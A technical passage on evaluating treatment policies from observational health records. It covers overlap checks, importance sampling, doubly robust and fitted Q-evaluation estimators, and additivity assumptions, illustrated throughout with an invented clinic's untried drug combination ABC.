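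One study tested several checks on data where the right answer was known. The data mixed participants in a trial of job training with people from outside the trial. Only the participants had a chance of both training and no training, so only they counted as supported. Each check's score was the average of the percentage of supported people and the percentage of unsupported people it identified correctly. Comparing the range of each characteristic separately scored 75%, and a model that learns the outline of each treatment group scored 82%. Propensities from a logistic regression scored 96%, and OverRule's readable version of those propensities scored 88%. The trial's strict entry criteria probably made the boundary easier to find than it would be in ordinary prescribing.

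Oberst and colleagues also tried OverRule on opioid prescriptions after surgery, comparing high doses with lower ones. Its rules covered 27% of patients, mainly those who had muscle or bone surgery, along with some groups of heart and nerve surgery patients. Two surgeons and a medical student found the rules consistent with practice. They were puzzled by one rule that excluded heart patients with urinary procedures, until they realised that hospitals bill catheters under that heading. The method was less good at finding combinations of characteristics that are individually common but never occur together. Oberst and colleagues studied this by removing all men with an irregular heartbeat from a set of antibiotic records. They advise making the first region cover at least 98% of patients so that the rules can pick up such gaps.

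A regression-tree search instead describes where overlap fails. It splits patients by one characteristic at a time, then by pairs of characteristics. It flags a subgroup containing at least 5% of all patients if fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the subgroup received the treatment. Its developers found twelve such subgroups in data from four published medical studies, only two of which the original researchers had reported.

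Nine of the twelve subgroups came from a study of barbiturates in 1,088 patients with brain injuries. One consisted of the 732 patients who had not had osmotherapy, a treatment for brain swelling that doctors try before barbiturates. Of the patients without raised pressure in the skull, 5.1% received barbiturates, just above the threshold, so the search missed them as a group and found them only in smaller, overlapping subgroups. Three other subgroups made no clinical sense. When the developers dropped implausible candidates for the drug, 173 patients remained, and the odds ratio for death fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

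The other studies concerned kidney transplants. In one, only 3.1% of recipients under 30 got a kidney from a lower-quality donor. In another, four hospitals had rarely used a new preservation machine before 2014. The researchers in that study had excluded patients under 45 because they feared poor overlap, but the search found no such problem. The search flagged nothing in the fourth study.

The search handles one yes-or-no treatment at a time, and its default thresholds suit common treatments. An analyst could code ABC as "received" or "not received", but if only 1.7% of patients received it, the search would flag the whole population because 1.7% is below the default 5% threshold. The analyst would have to lower that threshold, and there is no standard value for rare combinations.

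### Warnings from the model itself

All these checks use data on who received what. One can also examine how uncertain the outcome model's estimates are, but ordinary confidence intervals measure this badly. In simulations by Koo and colleagues, a standard method's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 59% of the time when many of the new exposures lay outside the data, and larger samples did not reliably help. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) likewise found that a standard method's intervals missed the true value more often as overlap shrank.

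Neural networks can be especially overconfident. Many are built from units that output either zero or a straight-line function of their input. Far enough from the data in any one direction, the units stop switching on or off, so the network's score continues along a straight line. The network then converts the score to a probability. If the score starts at 0, which means 50%, and rises by 0.5 with each step in that direction, after ten steps it is 5, which means 99.3%, even though the data include no patients there.

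One method is to train an *ensemble*, a set of neural networks fitted to the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions should agree where data are plentiful, so wide disagreement is a warning that the combination may lie outside the data. A Bayesian neural network works similarly, but it keeps a distribution of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set, and the analyst measures how much the predictions vary across that distribution.

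Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, used a model's uncertainty about treatment effects to decide when to withhold a recommendation. They built approximately Bayesian versions of several networks by randomly switching off units and repeating each prediction many times. If the estimated effect for a patient varied too much across repetitions, the system made no recommendation. On two standard benchmarks, this worked better than rejecting patients with extreme propensities. They explain that a propensity doesn't reflect how many similar patients there are, since it can be 50% in a region with thousands of patients or with four. But their method compares two treatments, so the results do not show how well it detects an untried combination of familiar ones.

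An ensemble may not detect that ABC lies outside the data. Additive models would agree on about 64% for ABC, just as estimates from two halves of the records would, because every model leaves out the interaction $\theta$. Neural networks trained in the same way can also share defaults. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that ensembles capture the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. This was most of the uncertainty in its experiments, but a missing combination is a different source of uncertainty. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensemble members continued to agree when the data shifted and their errors grew. Those networks analyse linked data, not treatments, but an ensemble could fail in the same way here.

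A Bayesian model can include $\theta$, but the width of the range it gives as a warning then depends on the analyst. The analyst has to state how large $\theta$ might plausibly be before seeing the data, and the data from the clinic's seven groups can't revise that assumption. If the stated standard deviation is 2 points, the model gives a 95% range of 60% to 68% for ABC and a 99.9% chance that it beats AB. If it is 10 points, the range is 44% to 84% and the chance falls to 73%. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the choice of kernel, the function that sets how alike the outcomes of similar patients should be, which heavily influenced its estimates of individual treatment effects.

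Model uncertainty therefore works better alongside the other checks than in place of them. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) describes a system that leaves the decision to the doctor if the estimated effect is too uncertain or the propensities show no overlap. For combinations, the first check should be to count how many patients received each one, since a count immediately identifies ABC as unobserved and an ensemble may not.

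### When a combination passes

Suppose the clinic's doctors, instead of a lottery, choose between AB and ABC, and that half the patients of every recorded age, sex and severity receive each. The data pass every check. But the doctors prefer ABC for patients who have someone at home to help them, and the records do not show who has such help. Half of all patients have it, and 80% of them get ABC, compared with 20% of the others. Whichever combination they receive, 68% of patients with help recover, compared with 48% of those without.

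The records will then show a recovery rate of 64% on ABC and 52% on AB, although the two work equally well. Comparing the groups' recorded characteristics, known as checking covariate balance, would not reveal the problem either. A combination that passes has patients who are comparable on recorded characteristics, but something the clinic did not record may still confound the comparison.

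## How is a treatment policy evaluated from records of different care?

A clinic that acts on a ranking adopts a policy, and it will want some idea of how patients would fare under that policy before anyone follows it. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating this from the records of patients whose doctors followed a different policy. The quantity of interest is the policy's *value*, the average outcome if the target policy $\pi$ chose every patient's treatment. For a single decision,

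$$V(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid S)\,Y^a\Big].$$

Suppose the invented clinic's lottery gave each of the seven observed combinations to a seventh of the patients. The clinic now considers giving ABC to a random half of its patients and AB to the rest. The value of this policy is half of AB's 58% plus half of ABC's unknown rate of $64+\theta$, or $61+\theta/2$. That is 61% if the effects are additive ($\theta = 0$) and 51% if $\theta$ is −20, which is 7 points worse than giving everyone AB. The records fit both cases equally well, but the standard estimators all still return an estimate, and their estimates differ.

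### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reweights the recorded patients so that they represent the target policy. Each patient's weight is the probability of their treatment under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which is the propensity:

$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i r_i.$$

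Here $r_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ recovered and 0 if not. The records do support a policy that gives AB to half the patients and AC to the other half. Every patient on AB or AC has a weight of 0.5 ÷ (1/7) = 3.5, and everyone else has a weight of zero. The AB patients contribute 1/7 × 3.5 × 58 = 29 percentage points and the AC patients contribute 28, so the estimate is 57%, which is correct.

The method works because a treatment appears in the records with probability $\pi_b$, and multiplying by the weight $\pi/\pi_b$ cancels the propensity and leaves $\pi$. This requires correct propensities and positivity for every treatment the target policy might give, but not a model of how treatments affect recovery. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that "off-policy" only means that the recorded rule and the target rule differ, so the estimate still depends on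 consistency and no unmeasured confounding.

Hospital records don't list propensities, so analysts have to estimate them. For a combination, they can estimate one propensity per component and multiply, which assumes that, for a given patient, the components are chosen independently of one another. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses this method for a chatbot whose replies vary in style and in the tool they use. In the clinic, three of the seven groups received A, three received B and three received C, so multiplying gives ABC a propensity of (3/7)³, or about 8%, although its true propensity is zero.

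For the policy that gives ABC to half the patients, importance sampling returns 29%. The AB patients contribute 29 points, as before, and there are no ABC patients in the records. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the estimate always falls short by the expected reward from the unsupported treatments. If $\theta$ is −20, the policy's true value is 51% and the missing amount is half of 44, which leaves 51 − 22 = 29. If $\theta$ is 0, the true value is 61% and the missing amount is half of 64, which leaves 61 − 32 = 29.

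The estimator effectively scores each untried treatment as zero, so the result depends on what zero means. If the clinic counts failures instead of recoveries, 42% of AB patients fail, and importance sampling puts the policy's failure rate at 21%. That implies a recovery rate of 79% for the same policy, estimated from the same patients. When rewards are zero or negative, an algorithm that maximises estimated value will therefore tend to favour untried treatments. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues with rewards between −1 and 0, such an algorithm may choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, even with unlimited data, if the worse policy gives untried treatments at least 60% of the time.

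The average weight is a simple warning sign of missing support. It would be 1 with full support, but here it is 0.5 because half of what the policy would do is missing from the records. Sachdeva and colleagues call this missing share the *support divergence*.

### Weighted importance sampling

Ordinary importance sampling is erratic when a few patients have very large weights. The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

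$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes but introduces some bias. With a single recorded patient, for example, the weight cancels, so the estimate is that patient's own outcome. Its average is the value of the behaviour policy rather than the policy being evaluated. With support, the bias disappears as records accumulate.

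Without support, the weighted form does not estimate the policy's recovery rate correctly. For the ABC policy it returns 29% ÷ 0.5 = 58%, which is the recovery rate on AB and therefore the correct estimate for a different policy, one that gives everyone AB. Dividing by the sum of the weights also makes the error harder to notice, because 58% looks plausible while 29% looked odd.

### How many patients carry the weight

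The usual diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the reweighted sample:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 100 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, and the estimate depends heavily on that one patient. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested effective sample size as a way to identify the riskiest evaluations in advance, and supports that use.

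Effective sample size does not test support. If the clinic has 7,000 patients, the ABC policy has an effective sample size of 1,000, because only the 1,000 patients on AB have nonzero weight and their weights are equal. Halving or doubling every weight leaves the effective sample size unchanged, so it doesn't show that half the policy is missing from the records. A report has to give the average weight as well.

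Long courses of treatment shrink the effective sample size very quickly. A patient's weight is then the product of the ratios at every decision:

$$\rho_{0:T}=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the target policy recommends a single treatment at each of five decisions, and clinicians chose that treatment half the time at each one. Only patients whose care matched all five times keep a non-zero weight. They make up one in 32 patients, or about 31 out of 1,000, and each has a weight of 32. With ten decisions, about one patient out of 1,000 is left. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that 25 of 3,855 test patients in its sepsis records kept a non-zero weight. In Rhee's stroke study, which had only two decision points, the effective sample size was 0.21%, low enough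 to rule out importance sampling.

*Per-decision* importance sampling saves some of this information. A reward that arrives at step $t$ can't depend on later treatments, so it needs only the weights up to that step:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\rho^{(i)}_{0:t}\,r^{(i)}_t.$$

In the example with five decisions, the estimate of the reward after the first decision uses data from 500 patients, and the estimate after the second uses data from 250. The per-decision form suits a condition like diabetes, where each blood-sugar reading can count as a reward. If the only reward is survival at the end, the per-decision form is identical to the ordinary one.

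Another common remedy is to soften the target policy, so that it gives its preferred treatment with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and shares $\varepsilon$ among the others. Suppose there are eight combinations at each of the five decisions, and that clinicians who depart from the target choose evenly among the other seven. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, all 1,000 patients have weights above zero, but the effective sample size only rises from 31 to about 35, so counting the patients with non-zero weights would be very misleading. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the effective sample size reaches about 84, but the policy being evaluated departs from the intended one at a tenth of its decisions.

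A small spread between repeated estimates doesn't show that they are accurate either. In simulations reported in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Rebello, Tang and colleagues, 2023), the variance of importance sampling estimates rose as courses of treatment got longer, then fell. It fell because hardly any recorded course still matched the target policy, so the estimates were all incorrectly close to zero.

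### The direct method and fitted Q-evaluation

The *direct method* fits a model $\hat q(s,a)$ of the outcome and averages its predictions over the treatments the target policy would give:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a).$$

The direct method uses no propensities and produces no huge weights, but the model's predictions have to be accurate for every treatment the policy uses. The clinic's additive model predicts 58% for AB and 64% for ABC, so the direct method returns 61%. With the earlier decision tree, which predicted 58% for both AB and ABC, it would return 58%. Averaging the three nearest combinations gave 56% for ABC, so the policy's estimate would be 57%.

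With several decisions, one version of the direct method learns how patients' states change after each treatment and simulates the target policy on the result. Another, *fitted Q-evaluation*, estimates the target policy's Q-function directly. It relies on the *Bellman equation*, which breaks the value of an action into its immediate reward and the value of whatever comes next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=E\Big[R+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid S')\,Q^\pi(S',a')\;\Big|\;s,a\Big].$$

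The analyst starts with a Q-function that is zero everywhere. For each recorded step, the right-hand side gives a training target, which is the recorded reward plus the current estimate of the rewards that would follow under $\pi$. The analyst fits a regression to these targets, uses it as the new Q-function, and repeats the procedure as many times as there are decisions. The policy's value is the average of the final Q-function over patients' starting states, with actions drawn from $\pi$.

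*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) correctly describes the method as more stable than importance weighting when the learned policy is far from what clinicians did, but the stability comes from using predictions where there are no patients. Suppose the clinic's table describes the second of two visits and the ABC policy applies at that visit. An additive fit predicts 61% for the second visit, and this becomes the first-visit model's training target for every patient, whatever care they received at the first visit. If $\theta$ is −20, all these targets are 10 points too high. Testing the first-visit model on held-out patients would not reveal the error, because their targets come from the same second-visit model.

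Proofs that such methods work usually assume that the chosen family of functions contains the true Q-function. They also often assume *Bellman completeness*, meaning that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the family gives another function in the family. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. The guarantees weaken as the records cover less of what the target policy does. If the policy uses ABC, the records don't cover that part of it at all, and Steier notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

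Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's value separately from the Q-values that an algorithm learned while choosing the policy. The algorithm takes the largest estimate at every step, so the winner's curse inflates its Q-values each time. In about 450 runs, Rhee found that the learned Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation.

### The doubly robust estimator

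The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the direct method and uses importance weights to correct it by the model's errors on recorded patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The estimator is called doubly robust because only the outcome model or the propensities have to be correct, not both. If the outcome model is correct, its errors average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the propensities are correct, the weighted errors average to the outcome model's bias, so adding them to its predictions corrects the estimate.

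Suppose the clinic's model gave recovery rates of 64% for ABC and 60% for AB, when the correct rate for AB is 58%. The direct method would return 62%. The AB patients recover 2 percentage points less often than predicted and make up half of the policy, so the correction is −1 point and the doubly robust estimate is 61%. This removes the error on AB, but an error on ABC would remain because no patient received ABC. If the model had given the correct 58% for AB, the correction would be zero and the estimate would again be 61%, whatever $\theta$ is. The estimate for an untried combination is therefore right only if the outcome model is right about that combination.

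This can also happen by chance. If ABC had a propensity of 1%, a sample of 100 patients would include nobody on ABC 37% of the time. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) points out that a doubly robust estimate with no matching records is entirely model-based, even if the treatment has support in the wider population.

For a sequence of decisions, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the estimator in a recursive form. It applies the correction at each step, working back from the last:

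$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(s_t)=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+\gamma \hat V_{\text{DR}}(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The estimator multiplies the ratios $\rho_t$ across time steps, so it is also less reliable when the effective sample size is small. Its agreement with fitted Q-evaluation is weak evidence that either estimate is accurate if both use the same Q-function, as they do in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026).

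All four results for the ABC policy follow from the rate that each method in effect assigns to ABC.

| Estimator | Estimated value | Rate in effect assigned to ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 29% | 0% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 58% | 58%, the rate for AB |
| Direct method, additive model | 61% | 64% |
| Doubly robust, additive model | 61% | 64% |

Giving everyone AB instead is worth 58%. Importance sampling ranks the ABC policy below that, the weighted form ranks the two equally, and the other two methods rank ABC higher. If $\theta$ is −20, importance sampling gives the right order, but only by luck, because it would return 29% even if ABC cured everyone.

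Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of handling treatments that are missing from the records. An analyst can remove untried treatments from the policy, which here leaves AB for everyone. The analyst can instead add an explicit prediction for them, which raises the estimate from 29% to 29 + 32 = 61% under additivity. The third option, considering only policies that rarely use untried treatments, worked particularly well in their experiments. This restriction limits the error in the policy's estimated value. If only 5% of patients get ABC, even a completely wrong guess about ABC changes that value by at most 5 percentage points.

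### When there are very many combinations

Importance weights get larger as the options multiply. In experiments by Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, the variance of importance sampling grew more than 300-fold between 10 and 5,000 actions, with the same number of records. Their remedy is to weight by an *embedding* $e$, a description of the action such as a film's genre or a drug's class, instead of the action itself:

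$$\hat V_{\text{MIPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p(e_i\mid s_i,\pi)}{p(e_i\mid s_i,\pi_b)}\,r_i.$$

Each weight is the probability of seeing a given description of an action under the target policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the records. In a small example by Saito and Joachims, the target policy has a 20% chance of choosing an action that never appears in the records. Every description that action can have also occurs with recorded actions, so all the weights can be calculated. The largest is 1.5, compared with 4 when the weights are based on the actions themselves.

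Positivity now has to hold only for descriptions, but the action must also make no further difference to the outcome once the description is known, an assumption Saito and Joachims call *no direct effect*. Suppose the clinic describes each combination by whether it includes both A and B. AB and ABC then have the same description, and the estimate for the ABC policy is 58%. This assumes that C does nothing for a patient already on A and B, although C added 6 points for patients on no drugs, on A alone and on B alone. If the description is "at least two drugs", the estimate is the average for AB, AC and BC, which is 56%. If the description lists all three drugs separately, nobody in the records shares ABC's description, so positivity fails again.

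This dilemma is general. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) notes that very detailed embeddings lead to much the same extreme variance as ordinary importance sampling, while dropping details can add a lot of bias. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) says that the no-direct-effect assumption usually fails in practice because a perfect embedding is hard to find. Saito and Joachims sometimes drop details deliberately, accepting this failure when the gain in precision outweighs the bias. This is sensible for film recommendations but harder to defend when the dropped detail is the third drug in a combination.

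*Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the embeddings from a model trained to predict rewards, so nobody has to design them. But the model has to extrapolate to produce an embedding for an untried combination. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that grouping similar actions into clusters also reduces variance, but that missing support is still a source of substantial bias when there are many actions.

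Rebello and colleagues use the fact that combinations have parts. Their *factored* importance sampling splits the reward into one piece per component and weights each piece only by the ratio for that component:

$$\hat V_{\text{fact}}=\sum_{d}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi^d(a_i^d\mid s_i)}{\pi_b^d(a_i^d\mid s_i)}\,r_i^d.$$

If treatment effects are additive, support is needed only for each treatment separately. In the clinic, the target policy always gives A and B and gives C half the time, and three sevenths of recorded patients received each drug. Adding the drugs' contributions of 10, 8 and 3 points to the 40-point baseline again gives 61%. The method relies on additivity, so it can't detect an interaction between treatments. In the simulations, the bias was close to zero without an interaction and rose rapidly as the interaction grew.

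The method also requires more than a health record usually provides. The theory assumes that each policy chooses its components independently, given the patient's state, and a lottery over every combination except ABC violates that assumption. The analyst must also know how the reward divides among the components, but a hospital records that a patient recovered, not how much of the recovery was due to A. Rebello and colleagues suggest merging components that interact. Merging A, B and C into one component removes the bias from $\theta$ in principle, but then the records must again include somebody who received ABC. The researchers tested the method only on two small artificial problems.

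### Which estimators put policies in the right order

A clinic choosing among policies needs to know their order more than their exact values. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well estimators rank policies on a simulator of sepsis, where the true value of each policy can be computed. The simulated doctor can give or withhold each of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, which makes eight combinations, as in the clinic. They trained 96 policies with different settings and ranked them with four estimators, using 10,000 simulated patients. They repeated this ten times and compared each ranking with the true one by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated order.

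| Estimator | Correlation with the true order |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation from a learned model | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |

The learned model gave almost every policy a score near zero but still ranked them moderately well. The doubly robust estimator did worse than both of the methods it combines. Its top choice was sometimes more than 0.5 below the best policy, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. All four methods nearly always had a good policy among their top five. Since fitted Q-evaluation needs a separate fit for each policy, Tang and Wiens suggest using weighted importance sampling to pick a shortlist and fitted Q-evaluation to rank it. With a shortlist of 24, this combination did as well as fitted Q-evaluation alone, except when there were very few patients.

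These results come from data with good support, because the simulated doctors chose among the eight combinations at random and every combination occurred often. In a further test, the doctors nearly always chose the best treatment but still chose at random a tenth of the time, and the errors increased slightly. The experiment is good evidence on how to rank policies made of combinations that occur often in the data, but it provides no evidence about ABC.

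Later work on fitted Q-evaluation is partly consistent with this. *DT²* (2026), which trains simulators to rank policies correctly, uses the method on the grounds that its biases tend to cancel when two policies are compared. In the clinic, whether they cancel depends on how much each policy uses ABC. Suppose $\theta$ is −20. Under additivity, giving half the patients ABC and half AB scores 61%, and giving half ABC and half AC scores 60%. Both scores are 10 points too high, so the order is right. Giving everyone ABC scores 64% but its true value is 44%, so it is wrongly ranked above giving everyone AB.

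*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) reported a smaller test, which evaluated four policies for an insurance approval task. Weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation put the same two policies at the bottom but ranked the top two in opposite orders, so a user who wanted only the best policy would have got a different answer from each. With only four policies, the test provides little evidence about which estimator is better.

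Fitted Q-evaluation also has settings that can change the ranking, such as the size of the neural network. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, therefore propose methods for choosing among candidate Q-functions or simulators, and report promising results for one method on a standard simulated task. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found that if each policy is scored on a set of records suited to it, part of the difference in scores comes from the records. It is safer to evaluate all the policies on the same patients.

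### What a data release has to contain

Evaluation can also fail because the analyst lacks details it needs. Hospitals often coarsen records before sharing them, for instance by leaving out exact ages. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out when this makes a policy's value impossible to determine. For the value to be determinable, all patients whose histories look the same in the released file must have the same importance weight for each treatment.

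Suppose the clinic wants to give AB to patients under 60 and AC to the rest. Half the patients in each of its groups are under 60, but the released file omits age. A patient on AB should have a weight of 7 if they are under 60 and zero otherwise, but we can't tell from the file which weight applies. The file gives only the overall recovery rates, 58% on AB and 56% on AC. Recovery on AB could be anywhere from 16% to 100% among patients under 60, and recovery on AC could be anywhere from 12% to 100% among older patients. The policy's value is therefore between 14% and 100%, and more records without age would not narrow this range. A column recording whether each patient is under 60 would remove this uncertainty, even without exact ages.

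Records that lack the detail needed to determine either of two policies' values can still determine the difference between them. Suppose two policies treat the same random 90% of patients by the age rule and differ only in giving the remaining 10% either AB or BC. The age rule contributes equally to both values, so the difference is a tenth of 58 − 54, or 0.4 points.

Lee and colleagues also looked at HeartSteps, a study of a programme that encourages people to walk. A later version of the programme used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When they grouped the minute-by-minute step counts into five-minute blocks, between 6.4% and 6.9% of the 6,590 time points could no longer be placed above or below the threshold. With half-hour blocks, the share was between 33% and 51%. Adding back the total for the previous 40 minutes made it possible to classify every time point. The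 data a release should include therefore depend on the policies people want to evaluate, and one well-chosen summary may be more useful than finer data that are less relevant to those policies.

Their results assume positivity. Even with complete records for every patient at the clinic, the value of the ABC policy could be anywhere between 29% and 79%.

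## When can the effects of separate treatments be added up?

Most models return a single number for the clinic's ABC policy, rather than a range from 29% to 79%, because they assume *additivity*, meaning that interactions are zero on some stated scale. The score for an untried combination is then a baseline plus one effect for each of its treatments, so a model needs to estimate only eleven numbers from the records to score all 1,024 combinations of ten treatments.

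### Choosing a scale

"No interaction" has a definite meaning only on a specified scale. Suppose 60% of patients recover untreated, and each of two drugs raises this to 80% when given alone. If the drugs don't interact on the risk scale, each adds 20 percentage points, so 100% of patients given both would recover.

Many medical models add effects on the log-odds scale instead. The odds of recovery are the share who recover divided by the share who don't. Here the odds are 1.5 without treatment and 4 on either drug, so each drug multiplies them by 2.67. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the predicted odds on both drugs are 1.5 × 2.67 × 2.67 = 10.7, or a recovery rate of about 91%.

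A third option is to multiply the drugs' effects on the failure rate. Each drug alone halves the rate from 40% to 20%, so both together would cut it to 10%, and 90% of patients would recover. This is right if each drug helps half of the patients who would not recover without it, whatever else they take.

If 90% of patients on the pair actually recover, the drugs have an interaction of −10 points on the risk scale and none when failures multiply. The choice of scale can also change a ranking. If a third drug alone cures 92% of patients, the pair ranks above it on the risk scale but below it on the other two.

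In the clinic, the scale makes little difference because the effects are small and the rates stay near 50%. Adding log-odds gives 63.9% for ABC instead of 64%. Multiplying failures gives 61%, but it also predicts a 56.7% recovery rate for AB. The observed rate was 58%, and the clinic's groups are large enough to rule out 56.7%.

ABC ranks above AB on all three scales because additivity assumes that a drug that helps by itself also helps when added to any other treatments. The top-ranked combination is therefore always the set of all treatments with a positive estimated effect. If there are ten such treatments, it is all ten together, which hardly any patient will have received.

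### Factored Q-functions

Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, apply additivity to sequences of decisions. They write the Q-function as a sum with one piece per treatment:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d(s,a_d).$$

Each piece $q_d$ depends on the patient's whole state $s$ but on only one treatment, $a_d$. So a vasopressor's effect can vary from patient to patient, but it can't depend on how much fluid the patient gets. With five levels of each treatment, the model needs nine numbers per state instead of 25.

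Tang and colleagues give conditions under which the sum is exact. There must be a separate summary of the patient for each treatment, and each summary must change only in response to its own treatment, independently of the others. The reward must be a sum of pieces, each depending on one summary and one treatment. The policy must set each treatment from that treatment's summary alone. The analyst doesn't need to know what the summaries are, as long as they exist.

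The proof adds one decision at a time. With one decision left, the Q-function is the reward, which is assumed to be a sum. With each added decision, the expected future value is also a sum, because the summaries evolve independently and the policy doesn't link them.

Real care may not meet these conditions. The failure of one organ can kill a patient whose other organs are healthy, so survival isn't a sum of rewards for separate organs. And if doctors start a vasopressor because fluids have failed, their policy links the two treatments. An example on a small grid isolates this second problem. Horizontal and vertical moves have separate effects and rewards, but the policy's later horizontal moves depend on the vertical position. The four joint moves are worth 0, 1.9, 1.9 and 2, while the best additive fit gives 0.45, 1.45, 1.45 and 2.45. Two treatments can therefore interact through the care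 that follows them, even if they don't interact in the body.

None of these conditions is necessary. Tang and colleagues construct a case that breaks all of them, yet the effects still add up exactly. A different condition is necessary, but they find that it can't be checked without knowing exactly how patients respond to treatment. The clinic makes only one decision per patient, so the only question there is whether recovery itself is additive.

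### When an inexact sum still picks the best treatment

An additive model can rank treatments correctly even when its estimates are wrong. Tang and colleagues work this out for one decision about two treatments. To illustrate their result, suppose 40% of patients recover on neither drug, 50% on either one alone, and 60% plus the interaction on both. If all four groups are the same size, an additive model fitted to them spreads the interaction across all four estimates.

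| Interaction (points) | True rate on both | Fitted, neither | Fitted, either alone | Fitted, both | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | Both, correct |
| −5 | 55% | 41.25% | 48.75% | 56.25% | Both, correct |
| −15 | 45% | 43.75% | 46.25% | 48.75% | Both, 5 points too low |
| −30 | 30% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 37.5% | Neither, 10 points too low |

With an interaction of −5, the model chooses correctly even though every fitted value is wrong. The pair is the best option as long as the interaction is above −10, and the model picks it throughout that range. Between −10 and −20 the model still picks the pair, although one drug alone would be better. Below −20 it picks no treatment, because the harm done by the pair lowers the estimates for both drugs, even though each works well alone. The approach is safest when both treatments help and their interaction is positive.

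These figures depend on having patients in all four groups. If nobody had received the pair, the model would predict 60% for it whatever the interaction was.

An additive model can still misrank a combination when the data include it. Suppose the clinic had tried ABC on as many patients as each of the other combinations, and only 44% had recovered. An additive model fitted to all eight groups would predict 54% recovery for ABC and 53% for AB. It would still rank ABC first, although patients did worse on it than on any of the three drugs alone.

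Tang and colleagues suggest adding a term for an interaction that matters, or going back to scoring each combination separately. Both remedies make the estimates less precise. With eight groups of 25 patients and recovery rates near 50%, the standard error of a single group's rate is 10 points. The additive model uses data from all eight groups, which lowers the standard error to 7 points. With ten treatments and 25 patients on each of the 1,024 combinations, the additive model would lower it to about 1 point. The error from ignoring an interaction, however, stays the same no matter how many patients there are. Additive models should therefore do well on small datasets and lose their advantage on large ones.

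### Simulated patients and real ones

This happened in the sepsis simulator that Tang and Wiens used to compare estimators. When the simulated doctors chose treatments at random, the additive model learned better policies with fewer than 5,000 patients than a model that scored the eight combinations separately. The gap shrank as the data grew, and eventually the separate model did better.

In the version closest to the clinic's problem, the doctors never gave the best combination for a patient's state and chose at random among the other seven. The separate model did rather poorly even with many patients, and the additive model did better. So an additive model can find a good combination that is missing from the records.

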